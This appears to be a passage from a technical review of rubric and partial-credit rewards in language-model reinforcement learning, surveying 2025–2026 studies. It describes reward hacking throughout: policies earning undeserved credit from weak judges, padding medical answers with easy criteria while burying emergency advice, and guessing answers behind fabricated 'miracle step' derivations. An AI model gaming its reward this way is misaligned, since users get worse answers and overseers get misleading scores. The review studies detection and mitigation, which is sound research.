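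Subtracting the trivial program's score from every score wouldn't have this effect under GRPO, because a constant shift leaves the advantages unchanged. The developer has to remove the easy credit itself or set every score below the trivial program's level to zero.

*Multi-step SWE* is a benchmark, so it doesn't show whether these rules reduce hacking during training. The rules also make the score coarser, because every value in an element must be right or every test in a group must pass. On hard problems, this can bring back the zero-signal groups that partial credit was meant to remove.

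All-or-nothing scoring also makes mistakes in the tests more harmful. If one of ten tests is wrong, a correct program has a pass rate of 0.9 but a binary reward of 0. A model can earn the binary reward only by writing a program that reproduces the mistake. Zeng and colleagues cite an OpenAI review in which annotators flagged 61.1% of sampled SWE-bench tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. Luo and colleagues guarded against such errors by keeping only problems whose official solution passed every test.

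## Audits of models trained on rubric scores

A high rubric score can hide three faults. The judge may credit something the answer doesn't contain. The rubric may leave out something important, so that even a perfect judge overrates the answer. Or the judge and the criteria may both be sound, but easy points in the weighted sum offset a critical mistake, as with the hypothetical answer that recommended five times the reference dose of sodium bicarbonate.

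Researchers can distinguish judge errors, rubric omissions and faulty ways of combining verdicts by changing one thing at a time. Regrading the same answers on the same rubric with better judges reveals the original judge's errors. Using judges who haven't seen the rubric, or criteria kept out of training, can reveal omissions, but badly combined verdicts can produce the same result. To test for that separately, researchers have to keep the judge and criteria fixed and change only how they combine the verdicts.

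### Credit that better judges reject

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues also used) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the answers. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

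Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge credited but hadn't credited at the previous check. The table shows what percentage of this new credit, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Subject | Weak judge, first check | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39 | 65 | 15–21 |
| Science | 63 | 75 | 19–28 |

Training had barely begun at the first check, so the 39% mostly reflects ordinary judge error. The rise to 65% is the evidence of exploitation, but it could have happened because undeserved credit became more common or because genuine improvements became rarer as learning slowed. The panel's scores suggest some of both. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 24.6% to 37.9% by step 250 and then fell to 36.0% by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising.

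HealthBench scores followed the same course, rising from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then losing about a fifth of that gain to reach 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.6%. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters did no better at avoiding undeserved credit. In their runs with the weak judge, the rejected share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The 15–21% figure may overstate the strong judge's errors. On a separate set of answers labelled by medical experts, the strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, scoring 80.2 on a measure that weights passes and failures equally, compared with 79.7 to 80.9 for the panel. Some of the rejected credit may therefore reflect disagreement between equally good judges. A modest difference in accuracy on ordinary answers can lead to a large difference in undeserved credit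 once a policy trains against the judge. The weak judge scored 76.3, only four points lower, but its runs produced about seven times as many undeserved credits.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this with a simple equation:

judge's score = true quality + bias + random error

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias in the scores. A constant shift in the scores doesn't affect GRPO, so the bias does harm only when it differs between answers.

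### How the judge goes wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 undeserved credits into three types. One of their rubrics requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The made-up answers in the table show how each type of error could occur with this criterion.

| Judge's error | Share of cases | Answer that gets undeserved credit |
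|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass (no mention of dilution) |
| Treats an implied point as stated | 34.6% | Mild anaemia is common in pregnancy because of normal changes in the blood |
| Accepts a related point instead | 29.4% | Total blood volume rises in pregnancy |

The mix of error types hardly changed during training and was nearly the same for both judges. Training with the weak judge seems to have produced more errors of the same types rather than new ones.

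Fan and Yoon tested whether credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted general statements instead, the same judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Deleting the required content lowered credit more than deleting general statements did, but much less than it should have.

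In one example, a patient with a new stent asks how often to have check-ups and whether this depends on the region. One criterion is that the model asks where the patient lives. The answer only mentions that regional guidelines differ, but the judge gives it credit anyway.

One such error can reverse an update. Suppose four answers score 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and the last score includes 0.2 of undeserved credit. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 1.41, but with the correct score of 0.4 its advantage would be −1. Fan and Yoon propose that the judge also rate whether the required content is present and whether evidence supports it, and that the credit not exceed the lowest rating. Removing these checks from their full method lowered accuracy on the hardest HealthBench questions by 1.2 points, though they trained each configuration only once.

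Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper warning sign, which needs no judge, for developers who cannot afford to run three leading models at every checkpoint. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are under the policy when the rubric is removed. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no warning.

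### What the rubric leaves out

Some of the problem remained even with a strong judge. In the medical run that used one, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

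| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges had no rubric, but their prompt told them to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's style, so judges with a more neutral prompt might have preferred that model less often. The results also depended on the choice of questions. On HealthBench, the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

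Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics omit too many ways for an answer to be bad. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Only 8.6% covers errors or things to avoid. During training, the share of criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Answers also became nearly three times as long.

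The longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims. Among answers to the same question, those that satisfied more of the criteria for included content tended to make more claims and more false ones, but about the same share of their claims were false. These are correlations, and the study did not include retraining the model with a better-balanced rubric.

Another measurement suggests that training mainly taught the model which points to include. The panel gave the untrained model 25% without the medical rubric in its prompt and 75% with it, so the model could already write most of the required content when given the rubric. Training with the weak judge never raised the no-rubric score above 38%.

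A reward that includes a rubric score can also improve results on a test that uses no rubric. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite search queries. They built a four-criterion rubric from about 100 rewrites graded by experts, and checked it against expert labels before using it. The reward combined the rubric score with a measure of whether the search found passages containing the answer. Compared with all-or-nothing rewards, it improved two measures of search quality by up to 6% and 6.7%. However, part of the reward closely resembled the test, and a short query leaves little room for padding.

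### Finding omissions before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for gaps in rubrics before a policy can exploit them. In one example, a rubric for a question about France's capital checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia still gets full marks.

The system has a language model write an answer that meets every criterion in a rubric but contains a serious defect. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now scores lower and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact. The cycle repeats up to seven times. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the revisions mostly made the existing criteria more precise.

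They then trained three small models with the repaired rubrics, and these models got the best results on 13 of 15 measures. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 33.6% with the repaired rubrics, compared with 30.2% with rubrics that a model wrote in a single pass and 28.9% before training. This is indirect evidence against hacking, because they didn't track undeserved credit during training. The method also can't find defects that its own judge misses.

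### Equal pay for unequal work

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum. Its main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions for 300 steps, with summed rubric scores as the reward. A separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then graded the answers in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on another set of HealthBench criteria, which physicians agreed on and which were not used in training. One example is whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

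Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, with the trained model's scores averaged over three runs. In one case, a user writes only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replies with 10,890 characters and fails both physician criteria, one of which is not to bury the emergency referral in a long answer.

The measured drop in appropriateness depends on the judge. It was 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 19 with GPT-5.6-luna, but only 8 with a model from the same family as the training judge. A judge related to the one used in training can evidently miss much of the decline.

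The proposed explanation starts from the expected reward. If pᵢ is the probability that an answer meets criterion i, a weighted sum gives

expected reward = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

Raising any pᵢ by a given amount increases the reward in proportion to the item's weight, however hard pᵢ is to raise. A correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care may carry the same weight as a reminder to drink water, even though the decision requires medical reasoning that the model can't do reliably and the reminder takes one sentence. The policy can therefore gain more by adding reminders, much as policy A earned a high pass rate without writing a correct program.

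A perfect answer would still get the top score, so this argument is about what a policy learns before it can write one. GRPO may strengthen the effect because, as with individual tests, a criterion's average contribution to the update is proportional to wᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the two criteria have equal weight, and the policy makes the right decision 2% of the time and adds the reminder half the time, the reminder contributes about 13 times as much.

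### Testing the incentive before training

The explanation's prediction can be checked without training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale. They tried three rewards: the usual sum, a version that groups the same criteria and requires every criterion in a group to be met, and the paper's full method, ProRubric, which also rewrites each group.

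| Edit | Sum | Grouped, same wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Rephrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the sum, mentioning an item raises the score eight times as much as deleting the key advice lowers it. Grouping removes the reward for mere mentions but doesn't create a large penalty for missing advice. Under all three rewards, deleting the advice lowers the score by at most 2.2 points, not much more than the change from harmless rephrasing. This is probably because the untrained model's answers already fail many groups, and a failed group can't lose more credit.

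### Criteria that must hold together

The grouped reward divides the criteria into K groups. Let qᵢ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion i and 0 otherwise, which for a forbidden behaviour means avoiding it. A group counts only if every criterion in it holds, and its weight is the sum of its criteria's weights:

Sₖ = product of qᵢ over all criteria in group k

Wₖ = sum of |wᵢ| over all criteria in group k

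R = (W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + … + W_K S_K) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K)

For example, the seven bicarbonate criteria can be split into two groups. One contains the dose, the reason for a partial dose and the pitfall, with a weight of 2.6, and the other contains the four criteria about the calculation, with a weight of 2.7. Answer A, which recommends the safe dose, meets all of the first group, so its score stays at 2.6/5.3 = 0.49. Answer B fails the first group because of its dose and the second because it never adjusts the result for safety, so its score drops from 0.55 to 0.

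Grouping also changes what it pays to improve. If the criteria hold independently of one another, a small increase in pᵢ raises the expected reward at the rate

[Wₖ / (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K)] × product of pⱼ over the other criteria in the group

In a group of four equally weighted criteria that carries 40% of the reward, a policy might meet each of three easy criteria 90% of the time and the vital one 10% of the time. Under a plain sum, the expected reward rises by 0.1 times any increase in a criterion's pass rate. Under the grouped reward, that multiplier is 0.4 × 0.9³ = 0.29 for the vital criterion and 0.4 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.03 for each easy one, so the same increase in pass rate adds nine times as much reward on the vital criterion.

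ProRubric uses two to five groups and gives each a *failure clause*, a condition that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it turned 32 criteria into four groups with weights of 59, 118, 36 and 20. The first group fails if the answer doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation. But the score is still a weighted sum of the groups, so an answer that fails only this group scores 174/233, or 0.75.

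### What grouping recovered

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B in medicine. Except for the untrained model, each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
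| Grouped, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, four levels of credit per group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric, one group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| One overall rating for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them raised appropriateness by 8.9 points compared with summing them, which is good evidence that summing causes part of the damage. Tripling the weight of critical criteria while removing credit for formatting and duplicates didn't help. Shortening the answers by 42% didn't help either, but they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length could still explain some of the remaining loss.

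ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost under the sum, leaving the model well below its starting point. Compensation between groups can't easily explain the remaining loss, because appropriateness was no higher with a single group, where the reward is all-or-nothing and no criterion can make up for another.

Missing criteria are a plausible cause of the remaining loss. When the researchers added one fixed criterion, which required every answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, appropriateness rose to 34.2 with the sum and 43.1 with ProRubric. Adding this criterion to the plain sum helped almost as much as grouping did. Some improvement was expected, because the criterion closely resembles what the physician criteria test. Still, the result suggests that the loss comes partly from omissions, which Mahmoud and colleagues blame, and partly from the sum,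 which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames.

Grouping criteria loses some of the resolution that partial credit is meant to provide. Four all-or-nothing groups allow at most 16 different scores, while a sum over 32 criteria can take far more. With a single group of criteria, about two thirds of the rollout groups became zero-signal, and coverage was 1.5 points lower than with ProRubric. Giving each group four levels of credit instead of two worked about as well, so the score doesn't have to be this coarse. In all the successful rewards, the judge considers related criteria together, whether it then returns a pass, a level or an overall rating.

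The researchers also tried a *KL penalty*, which discourages a policy from drifting far from the untrained model. With the sum, a strong penalty brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage fell to 28.4, so the policy had learned little. A weaker penalty separated the two rewards more clearly. The sum scored 27.9 on appropriateness and 27.7 on coverage, while ProRubric scored 48.0 and 30.5, keeping most of the original appropriateness and nearly half of its gain in coverage. Combining ProRubric with a KL penalty seems to work better than using either alone.

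Supervised fine-tuning scored highest on appropriateness, at 66.3. It used a published set of answers, each chosen from six candidates because it had the highest rubric score. Rubric scores can therefore be useful for choosing training examples even where reinforcement learning on the scores does harm, although the quality of those examples may be due more to the models that wrote them than to this selection.

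### Scoring on a changing part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, keep the sum but change which criteria count. At each training step, they drop a random 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria, always keeping at least three, and compute the reward from the rest. They score all answers in a group on the same criteria, so the scores remain comparable. The selection changes the next time the prompt comes up.

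In one audit, researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to separate test questions. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

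The table shows the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600, in percent.

| Model size | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped in all six science comparisons, by up to 7.0 points. The medical gains are less certain. When Yang and colleagues repeated the 4B medical run with 50% dropout, the model scored 23.1, compared with 26.2 the first time and slightly below the run without dropout. They trained most of the other configurations only once.

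Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. With 50% dropout, the 8B science model still fell 16.4 points from its peak of 69.8%. Without dropout, it peaked at 67.5%. Both peaks are far above the late averages, so stopping ordinary training at its peak would have produced a better model than training with dropout to step 600. But knowing when to stop requires a reliable signal, and the stronger judge costs at least 20 times as much as the training judge.

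It isn't clear why dropout helps. On average, it only scales down an answer's lead over its group, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation largely removes that scaling. The remaining effect is noise, which is greatest for answers whose lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 0.2, one from a single criterion and the other from four criteria worth 0.05 each. With 50% dropout, both lead by 0.1 on average, but the standard deviation is 0.1 for the first answer and 0.05 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that this difference slows the learning of tricks aimed at one criterion, but they offer this only as an intuition. Dropout wouldn't stop a policy from collecting many different easy points.

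Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, so dropping one criterion may leave another that rewards the same trick. Dropping similar criteria together raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. These gains are also no larger than the difference between the two 4B medical runs. Giving more weight to criteria on which a group's answers differ lowered the 8B model's medical score from 28.2% to 27.0%.

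### Where the auditors disagree

Training on summed rubric scores did the most harm in medicine, and results were mixed in the other domains. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a separate policy for each of four domains and scored appropriateness in every domain with the same four general criteria. Two judges without a rubric also compared the untrained model's answers with those of the model trained on summed scores. The last two columns show how often each judge preferred the untrained model, counting only comparisons where that judge had a consistent preference.

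| Domain | Change in appropriateness, sum | Change in appropriateness, ProRubric | Untrained preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained preferred, GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0% | 1% |

In writing, rubric training improved the answers on every measure here. In science, the two judges reached opposite conclusions. The trained answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have given more weight to completeness. It preferred the trained answers almost every time, even though nearly all the ones it preferred failed its check for unnecessary material. Whether training made the science model worse therefore depends on how much a reader minds the extra material.

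The type of criterion may explain part of the difference between domains. Many medical criteria give credit for mentioning an item, while the science criteria often require a derivation or a result. In science, naming an item without discussing it left the summed reward unchanged for 195 of 300 answers. Policies trained on science questions had to add real content to earn more credit, but their answers still became less focused. Grouping does worse where breadth is the aim. On a benchmark of research questions that rewards wide coverage, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the summed reward scored 62.9.

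Using several judges reduces the influence of any one model's preferences, but models can share a bias. On HealthBench's physician-labelled answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 for agreement with individual physicians, close to the 0.65 that physicians scored with one another. It did worst on criteria for complex responses, at 0.45 compared with 0.57. This matters because the trained medical models write long, complicated answers. None of these medical audits had physicians compare the trained and untrained models' answers directly, which would be the clearest way to find out whether the longer answers are worse for patients.

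## Whether a finer final score puts pressure on the reasoning

Language models usually write out some reasoning before a final answer. People may want that reasoning to be sound so that they can check the answer or learn from it. But an outcome reward depends only on the answer, so training encourages or discourages two lines of reasoning equally if they end in the same answer. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a model must work out what a program returns. If the model loses track of the variables but guesses the return value correctly, it gets the same reward as if it had traced every step correctly.

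A finer score changes how training ranks different answers, but two rollouts with the same answer still get the same score. In programming, so do two different programs that pass the same number of tests. Suppose the task is to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. Of the ten test lists, two contain only positive numbers, four only negative numbers and four a mixture.

One program keeps a running total and restarts it whenever it falls below zero. This is a sound general method, but the program wrongly returns 0 when every number is negative, so it passes six of the ten tests. Another program has no general method. It correctly returns the sum of an all-positive list and the largest number in an all-negative one, but it gets mixed lists wrong, so it also passes six. The first program needs a small repair and the second needs a new approach, but both score 0.6 with pass rates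 and 0 with a binary reward.

### How the pressure reaches the reasoning

Outcome rewards do affect reasoning, because some kinds of reasoning lead to better answers more often than others. Write c for a line of reasoning, y for the answer and R(y) for the answer's score. Averaged over many samples, whether training encourages c depends on how

V(c) = the average of R(y) over the answers that follow c

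compares with the policy's overall average score. With a binary reward, V(c) is the chance that the reasoning leads to full success. With a pass-rate reward, it is the expected share of tests passed. A finer score can therefore change which reasoning training favours, even though the grader never sees the reasoning.

The change can go in either direction. Suppose that reasoning towards the general method produces a fully correct program 20% of the time and a program that passes six tests the other 80% of the time. Suppose also that reasoning through special cases never produces a fully correct program but, once one more case is added, reliably produces one that passes seven tests.

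| Reasoning | Chance of a full pass | Tests passed otherwise | V(c), binary reward | V(c), pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General method | 20% | 6 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Special cases | 0% | 7 of 10 | 0 | 0.70 |

The binary reward favours the general method, but the pass rate slightly favours the special cases and would favour the general method only if that method succeeded more than 25% of the time. If neither approach ever succeeds, only the pass rate puts pressure on the reasoning.

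### Why right answers may favour sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that a binary reward for the answer is enough to encourage sound reasoning, on average. Their main assumption is that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Let p be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, a the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and b the same chance for unsound reasoning. In a large group, the mean score is μ = pa + (1 − p)b, and the average GRPO advantages are

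sound reasoning: (1 − p)(a − b) / σ

unsound reasoning: −p(a − b) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If a is greater than b, the first is positive and the second negative, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

For example, suppose 20% of rollouts contain sound reasoning and succeed 60% of the time, while the rest contain unsound reasoning and succeed 10% of the time. The mean score is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so sound reasoning has an average advantage of 1.0 and unsound reasoning has an average advantage of −0.25.

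These averages include many rollouts in which unsound reasoning is rewarded. In the same example, 40% of the right answers come from unsound reasoning, because it is much more common than sound reasoning. Each of those rollouts gets an advantage of 2.0, the same as a sound rollout with the right answer. Training discourages unsound reasoning only because most of it leads to wrong answers.

The result also treats all unsound reasoning as one category. By the same algebra, training encourages any kind of reasoning with a success rate above the group's mean. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a policy that recalls or guesses the answer first and then makes up a plausible derivation. If this shortcut worked half the time in the example, its average advantage would be (0.5 − 0.2)/0.4 = 0.75, and it would become more common. It would start to decline only once the policy as a whole succeeded more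 than half the time, and a shortcut that worked 95% of the time might never decline. Wen and colleagues accept that training can reinforce unsound habits from pretraining that happen to produce right answers.

The derivation extends to partial credit if a and b stand for average scores instead of success rates, but the assumption is then harder to defend. Sound reasoning may well produce fully correct programs more often than special-casing does, but its failed programs don't necessarily pass more tests. In the table above, a exceeds b with the binary reward (0.20 against 0) but not with the pass rate (0.68 against 0.70).

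### What happens to flawed reasoning during training

To test their argument, Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training on mathematics that rewarded only the final answer. They used pass@k and a stricter version that counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each attempt's reasoning several times, and the researchers checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

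On problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, the original model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k when both had enough attempts. On the stricter measure, the original model stayed well behind even with 1,024 attempts. Many of its right answers came from bad reasoning. The difference was less clear on two other mathematics benchmarks, and training did not improve results on a third, which includes many physics problems.

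Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and tracked it from the start. The share of right answers that had correct reasoning rose early and kept rising. But after 180 steps, when the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, a substantial share of those right answers still had flawed reasoning.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (*FAPO*, 2025) found less improvement. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on right-or-wrong rewards and had a larger model check the reasoning behind each right answer. Accuracy rose steadily, but the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. They had expected that share to fall, because flawed reasoning behind right answers was most common on problems that a model rarely solved.

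The two findings are compatible. Suppose accuracy rises from 20% to 60% and the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stays at 30%. Right answers with sound reasoning then rise from 14% to 42% of all attempts, and right answers with flawed reasoning rise from 6% to 18%. Sound reasoning becomes much more common, as Wen and colleagues predict, but a right answer is as likely as before to have flawed reasoning behind it.

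Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, report that answer-only training made the reasoning of a half-billion-parameter model more coherent on school mathematics. On problems that only the trained model solved, their judge found no error in about 85% of its solutions, compared with 0% for the original model. But their measure counts every solution with a wrong answer as incoherent, so the original model had to score 0% on those problems. The judge also identified errors correctly in only 57.8% of a hand-labelled set. The trained model also did better on problems that both models solved, which is a fairer comparison. Samineni and colleagues stress, however, that a solution without local errors may still not be a valid argument.

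Ding and colleagues also tried to discourage flawed reasoning directly. They trained a small judge to find errors in solutions with right answers, then scored right answers 1 if the reasoning was sound and 0 if it was flawed, and wrong answers −1. Shifting or rescaling all the rewards doesn't affect GRPO, so this is the same as giving 1, 0.5 and 0, which gives half credit to right answers with flawed reasoning.

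Half credit for a right answer with flawed reasoning has a different effect early and late in training. Suppose an early group of 16 answers has four that are right with sound reasoning, two that are right with flawed reasoning and ten that are wrong. The mean score is 0.31, so training encourages the two flawed answers, which score 0.5. If a later group has ten sound answers, two flawed and four wrong, the mean is 0.69, and training discourages the flawed ones. This reward lowered the share of right answers with flawed reasoning and raised accuracy on AIME problems and on GPQA-Diamond. The finer score puts direct pressure on the reasoning here, but only because a judge reads the reasoning.

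### Answers that don't depend on the reasoning

Reasoning can also be irrelevant to the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this in two ways. To measure *causal importance*, they cut the reasoning short at each token, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how much the probability of its original answer changed. If that probability hardly changes, the model had in effect settled on its answer before reasoning. To measure *sufficiency*, they deleted the answer from the reasoning and asked another model to work out the answer, once with the question and once without. The reasoning is sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

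Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, using rules that score each answer between 0 and 1. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer directly, without reasoning, was about 5 points more accurate than the one trained to reason. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason was 18 points more accurate. Because the reward depended only on the answer, it could not make the model use its reasoning on tasks it could learn without it.

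Adding a reward for either property raised both and left accuracy about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues also tried a stricter test that removes paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained. They didn't compare graded and all-or-nothing scores for the answer, but their results show that a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't by itself make the reasoning matter.

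### A rubric for the whole solution

The grader can also read the full solution. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* first surveys solutions that reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. In one case, a model has to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. After two failed guesses, it writes down the correct pair without deriving it, checks the pair only for n = 1, and says it is the only solution. The paper calls such an unexplained jump to a correct result a *miracle step*.

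Memory may explain many of these jumps. When the researchers made the model answer without any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the model can often recall the answer before it has an argument for it. A reward based only on the final answer then reinforces the jump to that answer.

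As a remedy, Gemini 2.5 Pro first writes a rubric for each problem, with criteria that target the known flaws, such as whether the solution checks that a divisor isn't zero. It then uses the rubrics to score many sample solutions from 0 to 10. Finally, a 4-billion-parameter model learns to give similar scores and serves as the judge in reinforcement learning. Its score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, replaces the right-or-wrong reward.

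The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps with each reward. The table shows how often four kinds of flaw appeared in solutions with right answers.

| Flaw | Answer-only reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 |
| Unchecked condition, such as a possible division by zero | 232 | 113 |
| Unproved assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

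Miracle steps fell by 71%. Harmless errors became more common, which the researchers attribute to longer derivations with more places to slip.

Accuracy improved as well. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the chance of at least one right answer rose from 57.9% to 83.9%, and the chance of at least one right answer with sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Only the second measure depends on a judgement of the reasoning. Gemini made that judgement after also supplying the rubrics and the training scores, so shared errors could inflate the result. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of human experts and found no bias towards the rubric-trained model.

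But the eleven-level reward also depends on the whole solution, whereas the two-level reward depends on the answer, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the extra levels. A training run with a pass-or-fail verdict on the reasoning would show whether those levels mattered. In a test without training, the rubric judge detected flawed solutions better than a model that gave a yes-or-no verdict from a general list of flaws (F1 of 0.69 against 0.55). However, the rubric judge also had criteria written for each problem, so the difference may not be due to the scale. Of the right-answer solutions to which it gave full marks, 17.6% were still flawed.

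A rubric score of this kind is process supervision delivered as one final number. The judge uses information about the steps, so two solutions with the same answer can earn different scores, which is impossible with an answer-only reward. But the policy receives only the total, which can rank whole solutions but doesn't identify which step lost marks. For example, if a solution has four sound steps followed by a miracle step, it might score 0.6. If the group's mean is 0.4, training makes all five steps more likely, including the miracle step. If the mean is 0.8, training makes all five less likely.

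### Sound steps in failed solutions

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how often a single score gives a step the wrong sign. They sampled about 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model and had a language model judge each step.

| Final answer | Solutions | Steps | Steps that got the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 388 | 1,928 | 350 wrong steps rewarded (18.2%) |
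| Wrong | 609 | 3,252 | 1,622 right steps penalised (49.9%) |

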